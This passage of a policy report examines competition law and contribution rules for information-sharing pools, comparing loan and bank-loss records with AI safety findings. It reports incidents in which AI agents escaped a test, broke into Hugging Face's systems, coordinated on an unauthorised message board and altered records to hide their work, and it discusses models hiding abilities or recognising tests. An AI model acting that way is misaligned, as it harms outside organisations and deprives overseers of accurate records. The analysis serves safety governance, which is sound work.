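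*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, asks the agencies to restore the 1996 conditions and add protection for data that are combined, anonymous or old enough. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants a safe harbour for collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20% of a market, as in the 2000 guidelines. That would do little for a credit bureau or other pool that works best when most of the market joins. ICLE separately asks for protection for data sharing that helps competition, including exchanges of cyber-threat information.

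### Does limiting access to contributors make matters worse?

Agri Stats sent its reports to the processors that had supplied the data but withheld the reports from buyers. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called it "a significant red flag" when firms consider information too sensitive for the wider market but share it with their closest competitors.

If a processor knows what every other processor charges and a supermarket doesn't, the supermarket can't tell whether an offer is good. Open access removes that disadvantage. The department did not challenge the price reports of an Agri Stats subsidiary, Express Markets Inc., because they are less detailed and available to anyone interested.

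Exclusion can also harm small competitors. In 1992 the European Commission prohibited an exchange in which the main tractor sellers in Britain saw one another's sales by model and by small area, and the European courts upheld the decision. The Commission argued that a new seller that stayed out would lack its rivals' data, while one that joined would show them exactly where it was winning customers.

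On the other hand, a pool may need to restrict access to members to prevent free-riding. Opening the pool to buyers also doesn't stop rivals from using it to coordinate. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that suppliers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, hoping to help buyers. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices rose by 15–20% within a year and blamed the rise on weaker competition between suppliers.

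A comparison with ORX suggests that the content of the data matters more than who may see it. ORX planned from the start to show each bank data only for the business categories in which it had supplied its own history, according to *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*.

| | Agri Stats, as the government alleged | ORX |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | Processors, but not buyers | Member banks |
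| Subject | Prices, output and costs | Operational losses |
| Timing | Weekly reports | Quarterly, with submissions at least six weeks after the quarter ends (2012 rules) |
| Detail | Individual companies and plants | Individual losses, by region and without the bank's name |
| Participants | The country's largest meat processors | More than 80 banks |

Both restrict access, but a bank can't use a list of other banks' frauds and system failures to decide what to charge for a mortgage. Borrowers also lose little bargaining power by not seeing the list. Restricting access does the most harm when the data cover prices that members negotiate with people who can't see the data.

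A pool can also share more with members than with outsiders. The British principles allow bureaus to give outside bodies basic totals, such as the number of accounts and the balances for each type of lending, but only members may receive analysis of how those accounts perform. Members therefore still have a reason to contribute, and outsiders get some figures they can check.

### Cooperation between AI developers

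AI companies have recently had their own dispute about competition law, over slowing down development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown to allow better safety measures. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this would make the subscriptions worth less. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged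 the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", without needing to take part in them itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that developers needn't wait for an exemption. The company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He compared this work to cooperation between airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

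The government has shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. By October, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley ruled out supporting any exemption for such powerful companies.

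In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement between AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports their answers anonymously. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One noted a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law. A third preferred regulation because developers' incentives don't lead them to remove the risks themselves.

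One expert doubted that a court could weigh safety against competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that case, an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

**Sharing a finding is different from agreeing to slow down.** If a developer tells its rivals how a safeguard failed, each rival can still fix its own model and release it when it likes. If they also agree to hold back their next models for three months, they have limited output, and the engineers' case becomes a serious obstacle. The experts answered a question about agreements to slow down, so their doubts apply less strongly to a pool of safety findings.

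Such a pool would still have several of the features that worry competition authorities. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and their findings would be most useful while they were new. A report about an unreleased model could reveal to rivals what its developer was about to launch. Anonymity would give little protection in a pool of five or six developers, because a detailed description of a model's behaviour could easily identify the model. Developers would also withhold from the public what they told their competitors, as Agri Stats and the processors did. They could have a much better reason, though, since publishing a way around a safeguard could help people misuse the model.

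Some proposals would protect information sharing but not a slowdown. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Someone familiar with the bill told Bloomberg in September that it had become part of the annual defence bill, but the chance of any AI legislation passing in 2026 looked slim. Lawfare suggests modelling a law on the existing exemption for cybersecurity information, the kind that members of the Cyber Threat Alliance exchange. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity in their new guidelines.

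Others see less need for new law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one. Miller, a lawyer, also finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Several of the Chamber's experts recommended an existing procedure, the business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. Developers could submit the rules of a pool this way before sharing anything. A favourable letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, as the AI subscribers did. Replies may also be slow, and one expert asked the agencies for "prompt (!)" ones.

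## How AI safety findings differ from loan and loss records

AI developers already exchange some safety findings without a give-to-get rule. Whether a rule would lead them to share more depends on how closely the findings resemble the records that lenders and banks pool. Findings range from common ones, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), to rare ones, such as signs that a model has deceived the people running it.

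### What developers exchange now

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

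- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and who may be behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously

The list has no separate category for misbehaviour by a model. It puts "model autonomy" under capabilities, which cover what a model could do, but a report of deception describes something a model has actually done. Members could probably file such a report under an existing category, but nothing in the list prompts them to do so.

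In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information of the kinds covered, from collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* doesn't give the number of items shared or break them down by member or category, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has shared a rare finding.

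No public document appears to require Frontier Model Forum members to contribute anything. The Forum calls the sharing voluntary, as did its executive director in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a congressional subcommittee. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) mentions the "reciprocal character" of information sharing, but only in the sense that participants usually both give and receive. Members may use the information only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, much as British lenders can use shared credit data only for certain decisions.

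The voluntary accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 could add to this exchange. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. These should produce findings, but the reported terms don't require companies to share them with each other, only to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that President Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

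Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors. Its founders haven't set out its enforcement powers. If it can discipline its members, it could make reporting a condition of membership, which the Forum has not done.

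The third initiative is a pilot that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed in October 2026. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and exchange reports securely. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he also wanted to learn from near misses, as aviation does.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Participants | Duty to contribute findings |
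|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Running since March 2025 | Six developers | None in public documents |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Five developers and Nvidia | None in the reported terms |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Not settled |
| Singapore's pilot | Proposed in October 2026 | Interested countries | For participants to agree |

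### How outsiders learned of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Mission Local, citing OpenAI's report, says the agents had exploited a software flaw during an internal test to reach the internet.

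Hugging Face, the victim, went public first, without knowing who had attacked it. The dates below come mainly from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

- **9–13 July:** The agents carry out more than 17,600 hacking actions, by Hugging Face's later count.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has broken in, and that it has told law enforcement. OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about the attack, not realising that its own agents were responsible.
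- **19 July:** OpenAI discovers an attack on one of its own software servers and starts revoking the credentials involved.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face replies that it already has, and OpenAI realises that the two incidents are the same.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were behind the breach.

No sharing rule could have made OpenAI report this finding before 20 July, because OpenAI didn't yet know it had a finding to report. Hugging Face had the evidence a week earlier, but a pool limited to developers of the most advanced models would have excluded Hugging Face.

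OpenAI later allowed an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that around 700 had taken part in the attack. Some had experimented with altering their records to hide how they completed tasks. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, there were limits to what the investigation established, including about earlier incidents in training.

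A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is right, OpenAI could have shared those incidents with a pool before the breach. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the breach had done so with OpenAI's consent, and that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it.

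**Reporting laws added little.** California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain "critical safety incidents". State officials said the breach didn't meet the threshold. Late amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The San Francisco Public Press found that three of the four incident types require that an injury or death has already happened. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the breach.

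OpenAI did notify the European authorities. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. When California passed SB 53, New York's bill was broader and would have covered evidence of increased risk even where no harm had occurred.

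### Five conditions that loan records meet

Give-to-get rules work well for loan records because they are frequent, comparable, checkable against other sources and valuable to recipients. The operator can also withhold them from a non-member without doing much harm to anyone else. Jailbreak reports meet most of these conditions, but reports of signs of deception meet few of them.

| Condition | Loan records | Jailbreaks | Signs of deception |
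|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Monthly for every account | Yes | No |
| Comparable | Yes | Mostly | Poorly |
| Checkable | Against other lenders, borrowers and public filings | By trying them | Rarely, without the developer's own logs |
| Valuable to the receiver | When the borrower applies for credit | If the method works on its models | Possibly very high, but hard to judge in advance |
| Harmless to outsiders when withheld | Mostly | No | No |

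### How often there is something to report

People constantly try to get around AI safeguards, so a developer can expect a steady supply of new jailbreaks. A weekly or monthly sharing minimum, like the Cyber Threat Alliance's, would be feasible for jailbreaks.

Serious misbehaviour by AI models is much rarer than the events that loan and loss records cover. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models had done, and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. It found a fourth in August and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no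 others of similar severity.

That is one incident for every 120 million transcripts. The rate shouldn't be used to predict anything, because Anthropic chose the transcripts for their likely relevance and all four incidents came from faulty tests by one outside partner. But it suggests how little a careful developer may have to contribute. If a developer averages one serious incident a year, at random times, it will honestly have nothing to report in about 92% of months and about 37% of years. A rule that counted contributions would cut off many honest developers and reward those with the worst-behaved models.

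Rare findings may become more common as developers run more agents. By early August Meta had also disclosed an incident, and in September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with a new system for tracking it. But a handful of reports a year from each company is still far less data than a lender's monthly file.

### Whether two findings describe the same thing

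A jailbreak has a text and a target, and a developer can measure how often it works. One developer may count fifty rewordings of a prompt as fifty jailbreaks while another counts them as one, but a pool can set a rule for this, as ORX did for losses with the same underlying cause.

One incident of misbehaviour is harder to define than one loan or loss. In the four Anthropic cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Under ORX's rule, the four cases might count as one incident because they share that cause. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident, as two because the agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, or as 700, one for each agent that misbehaved.

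Developers can also disagree about how to classify an incident. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' hacking was best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the company later walked the letter back. A developer that blamed misconfiguration would have had nothing to submit to a pool that asked for evidence of misaligned goals, but would have submitted all four incidents to one that asked for every case of unauthorised access. Banks have a similar problem with loans obtained by fraud, but the amount of money lost is the same however they classify the loan.

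A shared scale would make incidents easier to compare. METR (2026) compares them by overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and by deceptiveness. METR can apply one standard across companies because it does the scoring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If each company scored its own incidents, the most lenient one would look safest, just as a bank looks safer when it grades its own borrowers too leniently.

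In a 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that under mandatory reporting, companies interpret vague definitions differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. It also warns that very broad definitions produce so many reports that the important ones get lost.

### Whether anyone else can check

A developer that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own models. If it doesn't work there, the sender may still be honest, because the models differ or the sender has already fixed the flaw. But after a few hundred submissions, the other members would know whose jailbreaks tended to work, though they still couldn't tell whether a member had held back its best ones.

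Evidence of deception is mainly in the developer's own records. Outsiders could check OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach because the victim also kept records. If the agents had coordinated and altered their logs without leaving OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have had nothing to compare with that account. Even when there is a victim, an incident can go undiscovered for months. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

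A bank that loses €1 million will usually see the loss in its accounts, but an AI developer may misreport without knowing it. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set from runs that turned out to have internet access. If Anthropic had signed a statement in July that it had reported every such incident, the statement would have been false even though Anthropic believed it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says that Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its automated safeguards, which it hadn't noticed at the time.

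A lender knows which loans it has made, but an AI developer can miss problems in its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be better at concealing their abilities than the company believes, and may more often recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test produces no finding, so a clean record may mean only that the tests failed.

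**METR's October review was an outside check made without access to the logs.** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, using only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

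The reviewers could check whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable of catastrophic harm rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They could also compare the internal version with the public one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

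They couldn't establish whether the report was complete. Like an auditor who sees a lender's submission but not its books, they couldn't have seen an incident that Anthropic had missed or omitted. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk.

Closer access solves part of this problem. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for two assessments, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July.

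Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and those developers are the firms that would belong to a pool. An outside checker can therefore see evidence that members would not show each other, but it can tell them only its conclusion, not the evidence behind it. This may be less of a problem for findings about deception than for findings about research speed, since a description of how a model misbehaved needn't teach a rival how to build a better one.

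### What a finding is worth to the receiver

A lender knows how it will use a loan record. A jailbreak is similarly useful if it also works on the receiver's models, because the receiver can block it before anyone exploits it and add it to its tests. The Forum's claim that sharing has led to specific improvements is plausible for findings like this, but the Forum hasn't published examples that outsiders could check.

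Rare findings may be valuable mainly because they show other developers where to look. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a test. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached real systems during tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident by 6 August. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one company's disclosure prompted others to search their records or publish what they had found. If so, that one report was far more useful than a large number of reports about ordinary jailbreaks.

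An AI safety finding is hard to trade because the receiver can't judge its value without hearing at least the outline, which may be most of what it needs. Once a developer knows that agents have coordinated through a hidden message board, it can check its own logs for the same behavior without further help. Unlike a copied loan file, that knowledge stays useful after a member leaves the pool.

Contributing can also harm the contributor, to a degree that depends on how serious the finding is. OpenAI's disclosure led to a Senate investigation and drew interest from several state attorneys general. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Unlike a lender reporting a customer's default, a developer that reports deception exposes its own failure. ORX's members also report their own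 failures, but with an anonymity that a pool of six developers can't offer.

### Who suffers when the pool withholds a finding

If a credit bureau shuts out a lender, most of the harm falls on that lender, so the bureau can use exclusion as a penalty.

If a pool excludes an AI developer, much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in the matter. Suppose members know of a jailbreak that gets models to give dangerous biological advice. An excluded developer may release a model with the same weakness, and anyone could be harmed. To use invented numbers, suppose exclusion does 5 units of harm to the developer and 50 to the public. A developer that refuses to contribute can reasonably expect the operator to share the finding anyway, because withholding it would put the public at serious risk to do a small harm to the developer. The threat of exclusion therefore gives developers little reason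 to contribute.

This problem applies to common findings as well as rare ones. xAI signed the White House accord but isn't a member of the Forum, so it has no right to the jailbreaks that the Forum's members exchange. The Forum does plan to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

The Cyber Threat Alliance shows that a group can require contributions even when withholding information would harm third parties. It sets a minimum contribution for members, although a security company that isn't told about a malicious address can't protect its customers from it. When the alliance's president discussed the matter, it had never expelled a member for falling short, so the effect on customers was untested. The alliance also has many more routine items than rare ones. A company that lost access could buy some of the same information elsewhere, whereas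 a finding about an unreleased model has only one source.

Excluding non-contributors is harder to justify when a finding is urgent. ORX's quarterly cycle is fast enough for loss data, but a developer that discovers agents escaping from a widely used test environment may need to warn other developers within hours, before anyone has checked whether they have contributed.

### What very large bank losses suggest

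Very large operational losses are the closest financial equivalent to rare safety findings. They are infrequent and embarrassing, and each happens under different circumstances. Banks have nevertheless pooled data on them through ORX for more than twenty years.

The losses in ORX's banking database average about €520,000, 26 times the €20,000 reporting threshold in its 2012 rules. This suggests that a few very large losses make up much of the total. Pooling helps because many banks have reported for many years. If one event in 10,000 exceeded €100 million, the database would hold about 129 of them. If all 79 banks in the latest summary had belonged since 2002, each bank would have averaged one such loss roughly every 15 years, while the pool would have received five or six a year.

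Six AI developers with three years of records each would have 18 company-years of data, compared with about 1,900 for the banks. If such events occurred at the same rate, the developers would have about one on record.

Large pools make some statistical work possible. Cope, Piche and Walter (2012), in *Macroenvironmental determinants of operational loss severity*, used some 57,000 ORX losses from around 130 countries to study how the size of losses varied with countries' laws, institutions and economies, and found links that differed by type of loss. A bank that wants to learn from a fraud loss at a foreign competitor therefore has to consider how similar conditions are in the two countries. Developers would face the same question about models trained in different ways, but without thousands of cases to help answer it.

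Even ORX has few records of the largest losses. Basel II's most advanced method required a bank to estimate the yearly loss it should exceed only once in a thousand years. *Challenges and Pitfalls in Measuring Operational Risk from Loss Data* (Cope, Mignola and colleagues, 2009) explains why loss records can't support such an estimate with much confidence. Nobody has a thousand years of comparable records, so the bank has to extrapolate far beyond its data, and one or two huge losses can change the estimate a great deal. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided to replace banks' own models with a standard formula, partly because the models were complex and their results were hard to compare.

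Banks kept pooling records anyway, so the records must have other uses. A description of how a fraud got past one bank's controls can help another bank check its own, even if it doesn't show how often such frauds occur. Rare safety findings would be useful in the same way, as cases to study rather than data for estimating rates. A full account of one incident is therefore more valuable than a standardised line in a table, which weakens the case for any rule that measures contributions by counting items.

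The comparison is also limited because a bank's largest losses often become public whether or not it belongs to a pool. In January 2008 Société Générale announced that it had lost €4.9 billion on one trader's unauthorised positions. Under ORX's 2012 timetable, a member with such a loss in January wouldn't have submitted it until late May. By then the member would have had little left to hide, and its auditors would have noticed if it had left the loss out.

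When a model deceives its developer in a test, the developer may lose no money, so the accounts don't record the event. Banks would call this a near miss. ORX's 2012 reporting rules are based on financial losses and don't require members to report near misses. The loss database therefore leaves out the bank events that most resemble rare safety findings.

ORX Cyber is closer in size to a potential pool of AI safety findings. It has about 14 events per subscriber, so a give-to-get pool can work without thousands of records from each member. But it has several times as many subscribers as there are leading AI developers, and ORX hasn't published an estimate of how many cyber events subscribers don't report.

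## Drafting a contribution rule for AI safety findings

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) have already proposed a give-to-get rule for AI developers in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Developers would report safety information to governments and to one another, and only those that contribute would receive what the others report. They would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with one another, but would give details of how they build their models only to governments. Independent experts would also receive the safety information, but would contribute advice instead of findings.

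The proposal does not specify how much a developer must contribute or what happens to one with nothing to report. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists participation incentives among the projects someone should take up.

The table gives four draft rules for a pool of six developers. The drafts and all the numbers used to test them are illustrative.

| Draft rule | What a member must do to keep its access |
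|---|---|
| Annual quota | Share at least one safety finding each calendar year |
| Full disclosure | Share every finding above a defined severity, and sign a null return for each quarter without one |
| Shared testing | Run an agreed programme of tests on its models each quarter and share all the results |
| Open warnings | Send urgent warnings to everyone at risk, and meet a contribution rule only for routine data |

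A null return is a signed statement that the member looked and had nothing to report.

### One finding a year

Suppose each developer makes 0.5 serious findings a year on average, at random times. The chance that it makes none in a given year is e^−0.5, or 61%. On average, about 3.6 of the six developers would lose access each year, even if all were honest and looked equally hard. All six would qualify in only one year in 270. In about a quarter of years, no more than one would qualify, so no findings could be exchanged.

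The quota also penalises improvement. A developer whose better safeguards halved its rate to 0.25 findings a year would miss the quota 78% of the time, while one whose models produced three serious findings a year would miss it only 5% of the time. Counting findings over three years instead of one would help, but would still shut out 1.3 honest members on average.

In practice, few developers would give up access when they could keep it by submitting something trivial. If a developer values access at 40 and puts the effort of writing up a reworded jailbreak at 0.1, it will write up the jailbreak. A developer with a serious finding has a reason to do the same, because disclosing that finding might mean a loss of 10 from embarrassment, legal risk and help to rivals, while the jailbreak earns the same access. The pool could end up with six trivial reports and none of the three serious findings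 that its members make in an average year.

The quota can also delay reports. A developer that makes two serious findings in one year, which happens about 9% of the time, needs only one of them to qualify, so it has a reason to hold the other until January, when it would count toward the next year's quota.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) raises a similar worry about peer review, where a journal might require AI agents to review other papers in return for submitting their own. It warns that credit systems may encourage superficial reviews and collusion, especially when they reward quantity over quality.

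The obvious remedy is to screen out trivial reports, which companies that pay outsiders to find software flaws have recently had to do. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes how AI tools flooded these bug bounty programmes with poor reports. The queue at one platform, Bugcrowd, grew by 334% in three weeks. Platforms and software companies responded by requiring deposits that researchers forfeit for spam, capping the number of reports, and demanding a working demonstration of each flaw.

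Such rules also deter people who find serious flaws. In Oyama and colleagues' model, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9 but don't deter attackers, who never use the platform. If handling reports costs the software company nothing, the stricter rules raise its total costs by 9%. They save the company money only when handling reports is expensive enough, and that threshold rises with the cost of a breach.

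Screening seems likely to do more harm than good in a pool of six developers, since the pool would receive few reports and could lose a great deal by missing one. The comparison with freelance researchers isn't exact, because a developer that values its access has more reason to put up with the rules. But a demand for proof could still keep out good reports. In one case that Oyama and colleagues cite, a platform closed a security firm's reports of leaked private keys without payment, because proving the danger would have required an attack. Similarly, a developer that caught a model deceiving its staff once might be unable to reproduce the behavior.

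### Every finding above a severity threshold

A full disclosure rule works like ORX's completeness rule for bank losses. A developer with nothing to report signs a null return and keeps its access, so the 61% chance of a year without findings no longer threatens that access. A developer gains no advantage by filing a trivial report, and it breaks the rule if it saves a finding for next year.

The difficulty moves to the definition of a serious finding. The most detailed recent draft comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. In August 2026 it proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any incident in which an AI system:

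- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

They would also report some near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts and records of the tools the system used.

The draft adds that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing an environment was simulated doesn't remove the duty to report. Anthropic attributed its models' intrusions to a misconfigured test, but this wording would still have required it to report them. Defining reportable events by what the system did, rather than why, leaves much less room for argument.

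American state laws also offer a definition, but it suits a pool poorly. California's mostly requires actual harm, and New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to LawAI, a research institute on AI and law. One of the thresholds is a billion dollars in damage. A pool that required harm on that scale would exclude nearly everything its members could learn from in time.

The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI disagree about whether the definition should include near misses. The Forum thinks near misses and other early signs generally belong in voluntary sharing, because broad mandatory triggers could discourage developers from volunteering them. GovAI wants near misses covered by the mandatory rules. Including them would make it easier for a pool to detect under-reporting. If each developer averaged six reportable events a year instead of 0.5, an honest one would have nothing to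 report in only about one year in 400, so a year of null returns would justify some questions. At 0.5 events a year, it would take six years of null returns before the chance of an honest developer having nothing to report over the whole period fell to 5%.

The operator can learn a little more by looking at all six members together. As a group, they can be expected to make three serious findings a year, so if they all report honestly, there is a 5% chance that every member signs a null return in a given year. If that happened, the operator still wouldn't know which members to question.

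### When hiding a finding pays

A developer that hides a finding avoids the cost of disclosing it but risks losing its access. If c is the cost of disclosure, s the chance of detection and V the value of the access it would lose, hiding pays when

c > s × V

If disclosing the finding costs 10, access is worth 40 and the chance of detection is 5%, the developer saves 10 by hiding the finding, against an expected loss of 2. Disclosure would be the better choice only if the chance of detection exceeded 10/40, or 25%.

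| Cost of disclosing the finding | Chance of detection needed to deter hiding |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 40 or more | No chance of detection is enough |

The rule therefore works best for mild findings and fails for the worst ones, which are probably the most damaging to disclose. Developers may also be least likely to be caught withholding the findings the pool most needs. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research, government evaluators, companies that rogue agents had breached, and the AI firms' own disclosures. Only a developer's own disclosure is likely to reveal an incident that stays within its systems.

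A longer exclusion would deter more. If a detected developer lost access for five years instead of one, it would lose 200, ignoring discounting, and a 5% chance of detection would just offset the cost of 10. But developers would have to believe that the pool would shut out one of its six members for that long, and care about what access will be worth in five years.

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) analyses this choice for firms that share details of security breaches. It treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma like the one between lenders A and B, but with many players.

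It can be proved that sufficiently patient firms can keep sharing if they deal with each other repeatedly and a rating system gives them an imperfect signal of who has been honest. They do this by making their future cooperation depend on those ratings. This result gives some support to a pool that can't verify everything. It is harder to apply to rare findings, because for years a rating based on the number of reports would hardly distinguish an honest developer from a secretive one.

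Reducing what a developer loses by disclosing a finding has the same effect as raising the chance of detection. If legal protection and confidentiality cut that loss from 10 to 2, a developer would again break even at a 5% chance of detection. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from damaging reports before other developers see them, and protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part. In so small a pool, most of the reduction would have to come from legal protection rather than from removing names. GovAI recommends piloting such protection to encourage early and candid reports. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing a finding with other developers shouldn't in itself trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, or developers will share less.

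SAFE has no formal legal protection. Axios reports that the alliance is relying on cybersecurity's existing culture of sharing, and an Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback". The executive's remark is weak evidence about the developers with the most to disclose, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive.

### Why a duty to share can reward not looking

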